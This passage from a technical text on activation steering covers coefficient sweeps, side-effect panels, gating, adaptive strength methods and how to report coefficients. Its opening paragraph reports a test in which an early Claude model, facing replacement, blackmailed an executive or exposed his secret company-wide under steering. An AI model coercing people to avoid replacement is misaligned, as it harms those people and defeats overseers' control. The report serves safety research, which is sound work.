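Some behaviours increase at moderate coefficients and decrease at larger ones because another behaviour replaces them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but at high strength the model instead revealed the executive's secret to the whole company. A researcher who recorded only the blackmail rate would see it fall and might conclude that stronger steering was safer.

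This resembles the earlier example in which "happy" lost probability to "ecstatic" as the coefficient grew. So when a harmful behaviour declines at a high coefficient, the researcher should read the answers to see what replaced it.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that steering an agent to use tools more eagerly made its performance worse at intermediate strengths. At high strengths, its output became stable again but was qualitatively different. Lowering the coefficient from a tested value may therefore make performance worse. Stronger steering for persistence or attitude to risk made the agent ask the user fewer questions without making it do anything else instead. These vectors came from a sparse autoencoder rather than a difference of means.

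Other vectors have the wrong effect at every useful strength. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions within attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, that separate the two sets of examples and point towards the positive set. But adding them reduces the behaviour fairly steadily across the range of coefficients that leaves the text undamaged. A monitor that measured the activation's position along such a direction would therefore register more of the behaviour when the text showed less. For this reason, researchers have to score side effects in the model's output, even if they have a vector for each one.

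### A panel of untargeted behaviours

To look for side effects systematically, a researcher can choose a fixed panel of behaviours that the steering isn't meant to change and measure all of them at every coefficient in the sweep. A basic panel might look like this:

| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Accuracy on factual questions, and whether the model admits uncertainty |
| Bias | Differences between answers to prompts that differ only in a person's group |
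| Safety behaviour | Refusals of harmful requests, and of harmless requests that resemble them |
| Capability | Accuracy on maths, coding and reasoning tasks with written working |
| Decisions | Choices in tasks with consequences, alongside what the model says about itself |
| Style | Length, tone, format and amount of explanation |

The same panel can serve for many steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that the affected behaviour accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, and the steered behaviour for only 5% to 15%. Style belongs on the panel because the most common pattern in their results was a shift between elaborate and terse answers. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so a word count alone would miss most of them.

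The sweep should include at least one coefficient larger than the one the researcher plans to use. Using the same prompts at each coefficient removes much of the variation between prompts from the comparison. The researcher should decide how large a change in each behaviour is acceptable before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to treat a lack of statistically significant change as evidence that nothing changed.

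When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B with the skeptic or judge vector to make it less sycophantic, it still gave the correct answer to all 16 true and false claims they tested. This suggests that steering did not severely damage its factual accuracy. But a model that erred on 17% of such claims would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right, so smaller losses in accuracy could go undetected.

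A large panel also produces false alarms. A researcher who tests 20 behaviours at five coefficients makes 100 comparisons, and about five will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Ong and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. A simpler approach is to repeat any surprising result on new prompts.

Testing random vectors of the same length as v at the same coefficients shows how much of a side effect comes from disturbing the activations at all. If random vectors lower accuracy by four points and v lowers it by five, better contrast examples are unlikely to help much, and the user needs a smaller coefficient. If v lowers accuracy by five points and random vectors don't lower it, the cause is something specific to v. Several random vectors are necessary because their effects can differ widely, as they did in Kelkar and colleagues'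 tests on Qwen.

Vectors for unrelated behaviours are a stricter control than random directions, which may have little effect on the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared the vector for a word task with four other directions of equal length. On Llama, the task's own vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the effects of the others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. The study's two models differed in how specific the steering was, so a control on one model can't replace a control on another.

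Researchers can use matched examples to test whether a confound causes a side effect. Suppose the positive answers average 120 words and the negative ones 80, and steering makes the model wordy. The researcher can keep only pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%, compute a new vector and run the panel again. The new vector will probably have a different norm, so the researcher should compare the two vectors at coefficients that give the same target score. If the wordiness disappears, the length difference in the examples caused it. If it stays, the model may associate the behaviour itself with long answers. The same method works for tone, topic, format and the position of the correct answer. When matching would leave too few examples, the researcher can remove the confound's direction from the vector, though this may also remove part of the behaviour.

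### What a panel can't exclude

No panel covers every behaviour. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours and could detect only changes above about 0.1 points, so they could have missed smaller changes and changes in behaviours they did not measure. This matters most for rare, serious failures. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 3,000 answers with no failures, at each coefficient and for each kind of failure.

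The choice of prompts also limits the conclusions. In the risk-taking study, vectors made from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A side effect could be just as specific, so the panel's prompts could miss one that is large on actual users' prompts. It could also appear only after many turns of conversation or during a multi-step task. Results from one model may not apply to another. When Herbster and colleagues repeated their honesty and compassion tests on Qwen3.6-27B, steering with a fixed coefficient didn't lengthen the answers, a result they describe as specific to that architecture.

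Even if the panel shows no side effects at coefficients up to 3, they could appear at 4. The false-claim rate in the worked example would exceed 50% at that coefficient, and a behaviour that had barely changed could begin to shift or reverse.

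## Alternatives to a larger coefficient

Users can often get more of a behaviour without simply raising the coefficient. Better examples can give a better vector, a rule can set the strength separately for each token or prompt, and a second model can repair activations after steering. Some of these methods keep activations closer to the contrast examples, while others push them just as far but damage the text less.

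### Stronger and cleaner examples

A user can write positive texts that show the behaviour more strongly, much as a chemist prepares a higher standard. In the earlier example, the mean projection was 2 for the negative examples and 10 for the positive ones, and a neutral prompt started at 6. Moving that prompt to 18 takes a coefficient of 12/8 = 1.5 and puts it beyond the most extreme of the 250 positive examples, at about 15.6. If the user writes stronger positive texts with a mean of 16 and the same standard deviation of 2, the gap between the means grows to 14. The coefficient then falls to 12/14 ≈ 0.86, and 18 is only one standard deviation above the new positive mean.

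If stronger texts leave the vector's direction unchanged, the model receives the same activation as before and writes the same text, so the smaller coefficient is no safer in itself. But the user now has evidence that real texts produce projections near 18, and a reference set for measuring distances there. If the strongest texts anyone can write reach only 12, there may be no text that produces a projection of 18. Stronger texts can also change the vector's direction, because extreme flattery may differ from mild flattery in tone and length, so the user needs to run a new sweep.

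Bodin and colleagues varied the source of the examples instead of their strength. They made refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each, and rescaled every vector to length 1 so that a given coefficient always added a vector of the same size. They tried every whole-number coefficient up to 12 for weakening refusals and up to 8 for strengthening them. A vector's score was the share of prompts for which at least one coefficient gave the intended response in undamaged text. On Tülu 3 8B, an open model with public training data, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so with the worst dataset, no coefficient they tried worked for about a quarter of the prompts.

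Three of the datasets came from Tülu's training data, and their average score was 0.07 higher than that of the other four. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't known to have been trained on any of the seven, the same three scored 0.09 higher, so the advantage probably comes from the quality of those datasets rather than from Tülu having been trained on them.

Filtering can help when some of the texts are poor. If a share π of the texts is good, and a filter keeps a share t of the good texts and f of the poor ones, the share of poor texts falls from 1 − π to

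(1 − π)f / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, filtering cuts the share of poor texts in the positive set from 50% to 11%. If the poor texts resemble the negative set, filtering lengthens the vector from 50% to 89% of the length it would have without them, and the coefficient needed to add the full difference between good positive texts and the negative set drops from 2 to about 1.1.

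Bodin and colleagues tried filters that kept the examples the model was most likely to have trained on. On Tülu, these filters improved the score by only about 0.01 over a random selection of the same size. On Llama, they lowered it by 0.06 to 0.45, and the worst filter lost 41% of prompts to damaged text. To undo dilution, it would be better to filter by whether each text shows the behaviour.

Better examples require some writing and one pass through the model for each text, but they add no computation when the steered model runs. They are most useful when the existing positive set is weak, diluted or confounded with something else.

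### The largest coefficient that stays in range

A fixed coefficient moves every activation by the same amount, even one that already lies at the far end of the positive examples. In-Distribution Steering (Vogels et al.) instead gives each token the largest coefficient that keeps its activation within a set Mahalanobis distance of the positive examples.

To derive the rule, rescale the space so that the positive examples spread equally in every direction. Let w be the activation's offset from the positive mean and u the steering vector, both in the rescaled space. The squared distance after steering is

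D² = ‖w + αu‖² = α²‖u‖² + 2α(u·w) + ‖w‖²

The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the positive examples lie. Setting D² = ε² gives a quadratic equation in α, whose larger solution is

α = [−u·w + √((u·w)² − ‖u‖²(‖w‖² − ε²))] / ‖u‖²

As α grows, the activation enters the permitted region at the smaller solution and leaves it at the larger one. It is closest to the positive mean halfway between the two, so the larger solution is normally past the mean.

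Along the steering direction alone, the neutral prompt in the earlier example starts two standard deviations below the positive mean, v is four standard deviations long, and ε is 1.96. The rule gives α = (2 + 1.96)/4 = 0.99, which moves the prompt to a projection of 13.9, or position 1.49. A coefficient of 0.5 would have reached the positive mean. An activation that starts at a projection of 16 gets α = −0.26, which moves it back toward the mean.

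When the joint test covers more directions, it lets the activation move further along the steering direction. For ten independent directions, ε² is 18.3. An activation that is typical in the other nine uses about 9 of this, so it can move up to 3.05 standard deviations along the steering direction. At that limit, the coefficient is 1.26 and the projection is 16.1, beyond the most extreme of the 250 positive examples. The activation still passes the joint test, so a user who cares about staying within the contrast range should check the projection as well.

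Vogels and colleagues kept the directions that explained 40% of the variance and steered only layers where the vector separated the two classes well. The table gives averages over six models, using the same score for corrected answers as earlier.

| Method | One-token score | Free-text score | Free-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
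| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |

The rule changed behaviour far more than a fixed coefficient of 1, but made the text slightly less predictable. Much of its lead in free text came from short-sightedness, where it scored 0.52 against 0.05 and the judging instructions did not cover text quality. On harmful requests, where the judge did penalise collapsed text, the scores were 0.86 against 0.84, and the fixed coefficient gave lower perplexity on all six models.

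The method also steered more strongly than a fixed coefficient of 1. On Gemma 2 2B, its coefficient averaged between 0.12 and 0.33 over all layers and tokens, depending on the behaviour, compared with 0.08 for the fixed coefficient. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed values, so a full sweep might close part of the gap. Raising the distance limit on the same model slightly improved the results, which suggests that steering can still work beyond the 95% limit.

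Varying the steering strength doesn't prevent damage by itself. Vogels and colleagues also tested MERA, a rule that raises an activation's projection to a fixed minimum whenever it falls below it. They had calibrated MERA on a spam-filtering task. On two Llama models, it spoiled every free-text answer to a harmful request that had been good without steering, and perplexity reached 27.5 on one of the models.

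### Steering some tokens more than others

In-Distribution Steering tends to bring different tokens to similar positions along v. An instruction in the prompt works differently, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found. They subtracted a model's activations without an instruction from its activations with one, for the same response. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and left others almost alone. They therefore trained a small function to predict the strength from each activation:

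h ← h + α·max(0, p·h + q)·v

Here p and q are learned weights, and α remains as an overall control. Each behaviour requires its own training run, on answers that the model gives when instructed to show that behaviour.

A simpler schedule steers only the start of the response. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes three versions: a constant coefficient for the first few positions and zero afterwards, a linear decline to zero, and an exponential decline. The shortest version steers only the last token of the prompt. These schedules limit how much errors build up over a long answer. In the earlier example, where each steered token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 500-token answer had a 61% chance of not being ruined. If steering stops after 20 tokens and does no harm afterwards, that chance rises to 98%. The user has to check that the behaviour lasts to the end of the answer,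 because steering then affects later tokens only through earlier text and activations.

Another rule in the same paper compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial push, and steers weakly where the two differ little. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that such a rule needs two passes through the model for every token, which roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text.

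### When the examples offer no support

Sometimes no coefficient brings an activation near the positive examples. In-Distribution Steering then uses the α that comes closest. For the earlier prompt containing computer code, that α is 0.5, which leaves the activation five standard deviations away in the second direction. It might be better not to steer this prompt.

A support gate reduces or disables steering on prompts unlike the contrast examples. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, score how close the activation at the last prompt token lies to both sets of examples. They compare this score with those of reference prompts of the intended kind. If r is the share of reference prompts with better support than the new one, the gate multiplies the steering strength by

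g = min{1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)}

where p sets how soon the gate starts to close. With p = 0.9, a prompt at r = 0.8 receives full steering, one at 0.95 receives half, and one with less support than every reference prompt receives none. Prompts of the intended kind keep 95% of the strength on average.

Dalili and colleagues also tested a simpler gate, which uses only the distance to the nearest negative examples and works with any steering method. They fitted four methods on a test of truthfulness with Llama 3.1 8B and added this gate to each. Accuracy on school maths and academic knowledge stayed close to the unsteered level, whereas several methods had reduced it substantially without a gate. The gate lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 to 4.5 points, which is small given that Contrastive Activation Addition without a gate had raised the score from 43 to 61. Their full method, which also recomputes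 the steering direction as the activation moves, slowed generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and fewer steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered the score by 1.8 points.

A gate protects unrelated prompts but does little for the intended ones, because a prompt with good support still receives the full coefficient, however far past the examples this takes it. The gate in the full method also stays fixed after the last prompt token, so it can't respond if a long answer drifts to another subject. If the user wants to steer a new kind of prompt, the gate will switch the steering off until they add examples of that kind.

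### Correcting the strength by feedback

Feedback steering measures how much of the intended change is still missing and adjusts the strength of the push to match. Purely proportional steering leaves a permanent shortfall, so Nguyen and colleagues add an integral term to remove it. This term sums the errors from earlier layers and keeps pushing until they cancel.

Correcting for accumulated past error can overshoot the target. Suppose the error starts at 1 (the full gap between the means), each layer adds a disturbance of 0.2, and steering removes half of the current error. The error settles at 0.4. If steering also subtracts 0.2 times the sum of all earlier errors, the error runs 1, 0.7, 0.35, 0.04, −0.19, −0.31, −0.34, and then returns to zero. In some middle layers, the activation therefore goes past the positive mean, by up to about a third of the gap, because the accumulated sum still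 adds to the steering after the error reaches zero. Nguyen and colleagues add a derivative term, which weakens the steering when the error is already falling fast, and prove that this never makes the first overshoot larger.

When the full controller was added to a method that steers layer by layer, the share of toxic outputs fell from 0.68% to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and from 1.21% to 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. Both improvements are about the size of the variation between runs. Without any steering, the rates were 4.17% and 5.80%, so most of the reduction came from the layer-by-layer method.

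The user applies this feedback when computing the vectors, using average activations over the training examples. It doesn't measure the error on each new prompt, so it can't correct for an unusual starting point. It suits someone who already steers many layers and finds that the averages still fall short of the target, but it offers little to someone who steers one layer.

### Following the curve

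Keeping α between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee a natural activation if the activations lie on a curve. In some models, for example, the days of the week form a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is 78% of the way from the circle to its centre, where no day lies.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered along a curve instead of a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order. Moving along a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes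 shifted it to unrelated tokens. Across days, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

The method needs a labelled average at several points along the curve, but contrast examples usually supply only two. A user could write texts that show sycophancy at five graded levels, which would also provide intermediate calibration points. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labelled averages by training a network to recognise which activations lead to similar outputs. Its paths gave more natural outputs than the straight line and the fitted curve for days and months, but not for letters and ages.

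Wurgaft and colleagues steer only between known points. A user could extend the fitted curve beyond the strongest examples, but that would still be extrapolation, with a more complicated formula. Following the curve is therefore useful for quantities with known intermediate values, but helps little when the target lies beyond every example.

### Moving activations back

The last option is to steer as hard as necessary and then repair the result. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from ordinary web text. Diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, learn to turn noise into realistic data step by step. To repair a steered activation, they mix it with an equal share of noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in about 20 steps. This tends to produce an activation like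 those from real text, while keeping enough of the steered one to preserve its meaning. More noise makes the repair stronger but destroys more of the steered activation.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the repair gave stronger personas at the same fluency. In the "evil" example, text steered at a coefficient of 3 with the repair was as fluent as text steered at 2 without it. Both scored only 34 out of 100, so neither setting would suit most users. In a test on a smaller model, the repair helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the average activation.

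The diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter language model has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it about 20 times per token takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor. Applying the repair to unsteered activations also slightly worsened the language model's predictions. The diffusion model treats each token separately, so it can return an activation that is realistic in itself but doesn't fit the surrounding text. Luo and colleagues' method therefore makes sense mainly for research that needs very strong steering, or for someone who already has a trained diffusion model for the right layer.

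### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A steering method can look better simply because it was applied more strongly. In the toxicity tests by Dalili and colleagues, Contrastive Activation Addition on Falcon 7B reduced the toxicity score to 0.076, compared with 0.138 for their own method. But its perplexity was 75.6, compared with 15.3 for theirs, so much of its apparent advantage may come from degraded text. Using equal coefficients doesn't make the comparison fair, because a coefficient of 1 means something different in each method.

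Heyman and Vandeputte compare methods by their target scores at the same coherence, using a binary search to find the coefficient that gives each method a coherence of 80 out of 100. Suppose coherence is 92 at a coefficient of 2 and 60 at 4. The researcher next tries the midpoint, 3. If coherence there is 76, the right coefficient is between 2 and 3, so the researcher tries 2.5 and finds 84. The target score is 62 at 2.5 and 70 at 3. Since 80 is halfway between 84 and 76, interpolation gives a target score of 66. Each trial halves the remaining interval, so the search needs far fewer runs than a fine sweep.

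The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. If coherence dips and recovers, several coefficients can give an average score of 80, and the search finds only one of them. An average of 80 can also mean that every answer is slightly awkward, or that four in five are perfect and the rest are nonsense. A comparison for practical use should therefore include the share of nonsense answers.

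The table shows results for methods that steer a single layer, averaged over the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The target score runs from 0 to 100.

| Method at a coherence of 80 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, constant strength | 46 | 50 | 75 |
| Trained vector, constant strength | 79 | 89 | 72 |
| Trained vector, strength set per token | 91 | 99 | 83 |

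On the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from training the vector to imitate an instruction, and varying the strength by token added another 10 to 12 points. On Qwen, only varying the strength by token helped. When trained vectors steered every layer, constant and per-token strength performed about equally well.

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the methods at the level of coherence that a plain written instruction achieved. The instruction scored 92, 96 and 72 on the three models, while the best single-layer method scored 67, 75 and 61. A user who controls the prompt has good reason to try an instruction before the more elaborate steering methods.

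### The case for simply raising α

Raising α needs no new examples, no training and no extra computation per token. A sweep also provides more direct evidence of what the model writes at each coefficient than a distance limit or a fitted curve does. If a coefficient of 3 gives good text and acceptable side effects on several hundred realistic prompts, the user has little reason to reject it just for lying outside the contrast range.

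The alternatives still need tuning. In-Distribution Steering has a distance limit, a number of directions and a threshold for choosing layers. The gate has p, the feedback controller has three strengths, and the diffusion repair has a noise level. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* similarly criticizes adaptive methods for still needing sweeps over the settings that control how much or when to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the usual choice of strength as ad hoc tuning, which can make steering fail or damage the model. A measured sweep with separate quality scores addresses much of that criticism.

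A fixed coefficient chosen by a sweep is hardest to justify when real prompts will differ from the tested ones, or when rare failures would be serious. A coefficient that works on average may still push a few activations much too far, and a sweep of a few hundred prompts may not include any where this happens.

### A decision table

The user should first set limits for the target behaviour, coherence and side effects, then sweep fixed coefficients. At each coefficient, Herbster and colleagues track four other quantities that help explain a failure: the position along the steering direction, the total size of the shift, the predictability of the text, and the length of the response. They calculate the first three over only the first 50 tokens of each response so that long answers don't distort the comparison. The user still has to check whole answers, in case the text collapses later.

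The numbers in this table are invented. The target score is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour, and coherence is scored from 0 to 100. The side effect is the loss of factual accuracy in percentage points, measured on the intended kind of prompt and on unrelated prompts.

| Setting | Target | Coherence | Loss, intended prompts | Loss, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 40 | 94 | 1 | 2 |
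| α = 2 | 58 | 90 | 2 | 5 |
| α = 2.5 | 69 | 86 | 3 | 8 |
| α = 3 | 76 | 78 | 5 | 12 |
| α = 2.5 with a gate | 66 | 87 | 3 | 1 |
| Stronger examples, α = 1.5 | 75 | 88 | 2 | 7 |
| Stronger examples, α = 1.5 with a gate | 72 | 88 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the user requires a target score of at least 65, a coherence of at least 85 and a loss of at most 3 points. If the model will receive only the intended kind of prompt, the last column doesn't matter. A coefficient of 2.5 meets every limit, so the user can stop there.

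None of the fixed coefficients is acceptable if the model will also receive unrelated prompts. The coefficient of 2.5 fails only on those prompts, so the natural remedy is a gate that applies steering only to relevant ones. The gate reduces the loss to 1 point and leaves the target score at 66, just above the minimum of 65. With 300 independent answers, the standard error of that score is about 2.7 points, so the true value could easily be below 65. Using the stronger examples with a gate raises the score to 72. That safer margin is worth a day spent writing the examples if the system will run for months.

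Comparing the stronger examples with α = 2.5 also understates their advantage. Without a gate, their target score is 6 points higher, and their coherence is higher too. Interpolating between the fixed coefficients of 2 and 2.5 gives a target score of 63.5 at the stronger examples' coherence of 88, so their advantage at equal coherence is 11.5 points.

The remedy depends on how steering failed. If the text becomes incoherent while the target score is high, the user could try setting the strength separately for each token or steering only the start of the response. If accuracy falls on the intended prompts, the user should first suspect a confound in the examples. If the target score stops rising while the text is still good, a larger coefficient is unlikely to help, and the user should check whether the vector represents the intended behaviour at all.

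The user should test the chosen setting on new prompts, as after any sweep. If no setting passes, the remaining choices are to use a written instruction, retrain the model or accept less of the behaviour.

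## What a coefficient value means and how to report it

People often report a steering setting as a single number, such as α = 4. That number isn't enough to repeat the intervention, because it multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer, the contrast examples and any rescaling. Even when the length is known, the coefficient may measure only how far the activation moved.

### One push in several units

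In the earlier example, the mean projections were 2 and 10, so the unscaled steering vector was 8 long, and each class had a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that a typical activation is 32 long. A coefficient of 3 then adds a vector of length 24. Dividing 24 by the size of each unit gives the coefficient that different researchers would report for this one push:

| Unit | Size of the unit | Reported coefficient |
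|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between the two sets | 8 | 3 |
| Vector of length 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Typical activation length | 32 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 2 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of both classes together | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Largest projection among the examples | 15.6 | 1.5 |

All of these units are in use. *IDEEA* (2026) rescales its vectors to length 1 and multiplies them by the standard deviation of the activations at each attention head. The AXBENCH benchmark uses the largest projection, and the equivalent for a sparse autoencoder is a feature's highest value on some set of texts.

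Luo and colleagues multiply the coefficient by an average activation length measured in advance, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* multiplies it by each activation's own length. For an activation of length 64, twice the average, a coefficient of 0.75 adds 24 under the first convention and 48 under the second. The average also depends on which tokens are included. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token of a prompt has its own distribution of lengths in Llama and Qwen models, so it is better to leave that token out, as Luo and colleagues do.

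A steering coefficient can be expressed in mean differences or in activation lengths, and confusing the two can ruin an experiment. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) used a fear vector to steer a model that judges from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings are safe. At the three steered layers, the mean differences had lengths of 33 to 59, and the activations had lengths of about 244 to 391. The paper gives its coefficients as multiples of the mean difference, and its main setting is 0.5. A reader who took this to mean half an activation length would steer about seven times too strongly.

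Some steering methods have no equivalent coefficient. One that rotates activations uses an angle, and one that moves them part of the way to a target uses a fraction between 0 and 1. To compare these with vector addition, a researcher has to measure how far each method moves the activations.

### Why 5,000 on one model and 500 on another

Kelkar and colleagues swept coefficients up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are smaller. They chose this factor of ten by watching where each model's output broke down, rather than calculating it from measured activation lengths, and they list this as a limitation. A coefficient of 2,000 on Gemma may therefore be a different fraction of the activation's length than a coefficient of 200 on Qwen.

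Using one model's coefficient on another without conversion can ruin the output, as happened in one of their own tests. They steered Qwen with a random vector at a coefficient of 2,000, a default left over from the Gemma configuration. This was ten times the value they had selected for Qwen's critical roles, and all 16 responses were repetitive and answered nothing.

The same problem can occur within a single model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the typical activation length in a model with 2 billion parameters was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The steering method multiplied its coefficients by this length, so the same coefficients produced a push 2.5 times as large at layer 24. The text became incoherent there, which the paper attributes to the larger push.

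Explanations for such differences need checking too. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. It attributes most of the gap to how the two sparse autoencoders scale their vectors, but its formula removes that difference by dividing each vector by its length before multiplying by the coefficient. The vectors added to Gemma's activations were therefore that much longer, perhaps because Gemma's activations are longer as well. The paper's recommendation to publish the vector's original length alongside the coefficient is still good advice.

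Mismatched units can also create false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. When they used the same raw coefficient for every model, the effect grew steadily with model size, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient pushed more than twice as hard in some models as in others. When they measured strength relative to activation length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though their confidence interval still allows a moderate increase with size.

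The units weren't the only cause, since the trend also lost significance in raw units once the score subtracted the effect on a control concept. Better units alone didn't help much either. At a fixed strength of one activation length, the share of concepts that passed the test ranged from 25% to 88% across models.

Converting units makes two pushes equally long, but later layers can still respond to them very differently. In another example, Raj set every push to 20% of the average activation length at its layer, steered one of seven behaviours and measured the others. The average change in their probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested.

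### Distance, concept and behaviour

People read a coefficient as the distance an activation moved, the amount of a concept the activation contains, or the strength of the resulting behaviour. Doubling the coefficient reliably doubles only the distance.

At the steered layer, the distance from the original activation is α times the length of v, so doubling α exactly doubles that distance, but not the distance from other points. For example, a neutral prompt that starts at position 0.5 moves to 1.5 with a coefficient of 1 and to 2.5 with a coefficient of 2. Its distance past the positive mean, which is at position 1, triples from 0.5 to 1.5.

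The relation is also looser in later layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the activation after the last layer as

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add, and prove that R(α) stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. Suppose v is 8 long and steering can change R by at most 20 units. At a coefficient of 100, the final activation has moved between 780 and 820 units, so doubling the coefficient roughly doubles the distance. At a coefficient of 1, it has moved by anything from 0 to 28 units, because the later layers could cancel the push completely or add to it, and doubling the coefficient could leave the distance unchanged or more than double it. Useful coefficients are usually in this lower range.

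The coefficient α represents an amount of a concept only if the linear representation hypothesis holds, and even then it measures only what steering adds. Going from α = 1 to α = 2 therefore doubles the total only if the activation contained none of the concept before steering. Similarly, 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. At α = 0 the model is unsteered, but its text may still be sycophantic.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* also gives evidence against the assumption that a steering vector consists of its concept. Shukla used sparse autoencoders to split a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's steering vectors for 950 concepts into features. If a vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be among its main components. That feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, with any of the four steering methods and at any of the five layers tested. This counts against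 reading α as an amount of the labelled concept, but an autoencoder can also split a concept across many features or miss it, so some of the failures may come from the autoencoder.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion without autoencoders. It proves that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on a model's output. In its experiments, vectors with an added perpendicular component kept 95% to 100% of the original steering effect. If adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to v leaves the behaviour unchanged, the new vector is 41% longer, so the same coefficient moves activations 41% further without changing the behaviour. Successful steering therefore doesn't establish what the vector represents or how much of it is present.

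Whether behaviour changes in proportion to the coefficient depends on how one measures behaviour. In the example with "happy" and "ecstatic", raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 raised the probability of a joyful token from 33% to 83%, but raising it from 2 to 3 added only 15 percentage points. The change in log-odds comes closest to being proportional, but only over a limited range.

Different measures of a coefficient's effect can move in opposite directions. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the unsteered model labelled 10 of 65 buildings unsafe, although 37 were. Steering towards fear at one coefficient raised the number to 38, and macro-F1, an average of accuracy over the three safety labels, rose from 0.38 to 0.56. But a statistic that measures skill separately from willingness to raise the alarm fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model had become worse at telling unsafe buildings from the rest. Macro-F1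 rose mainly because the unsteered model had been far too reluctant to call a building unsafe. Kocielnik and colleagues found a comparable split between reported and actual risk-taking.

### One direction, four tasks

The strongest evidence against treating the coefficient as an intensity comes from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026). Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steers a language model for four different tasks, one at each of four coefficients. One task was to write answers with a negative tone. Increasing this vector's coefficient therefore replaces one behaviour with another, which contradicts Olah's "intensity as scaling".

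A second experiment contradicts "composition as addition". Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task but steer for an unrelated third task when added together. Testing each vector separately would not reveal this behaviour.

Applying four different coefficients along one direction moves an activation to four different points. The later layers are nonlinear, so they can respond differently to each point. A steering vector in a model like Llama 2 7B has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is probably more than enough to meet a separate requirement at each of the four points.

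One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt used gradient descent to adjust them until they had the desired effects, whereas a difference of means comes from activations that real texts produced. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis describes directions that the model uses, and a vector built to break the pattern isn't one of them.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural and rejects it. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also odd, and Hewitt sees no reason to consider it, or a vector from a sparse autoencoder, more natural than a trained vector. Trained vectors also steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

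This reply is only partly convincing. Nobody has a good definition of naturalness, and steering well isn't a sign that a vector is artificial. But the vectors were selected differently, and that difference doesn't depend on any definition. Hewitt searched for a vector with four separate effects, while a researcher who subtracts two means doesn't search at all. If only one direction in a billion had all four effects, gradient descent might still find it, but a difference of means almost certainly wouldn't.

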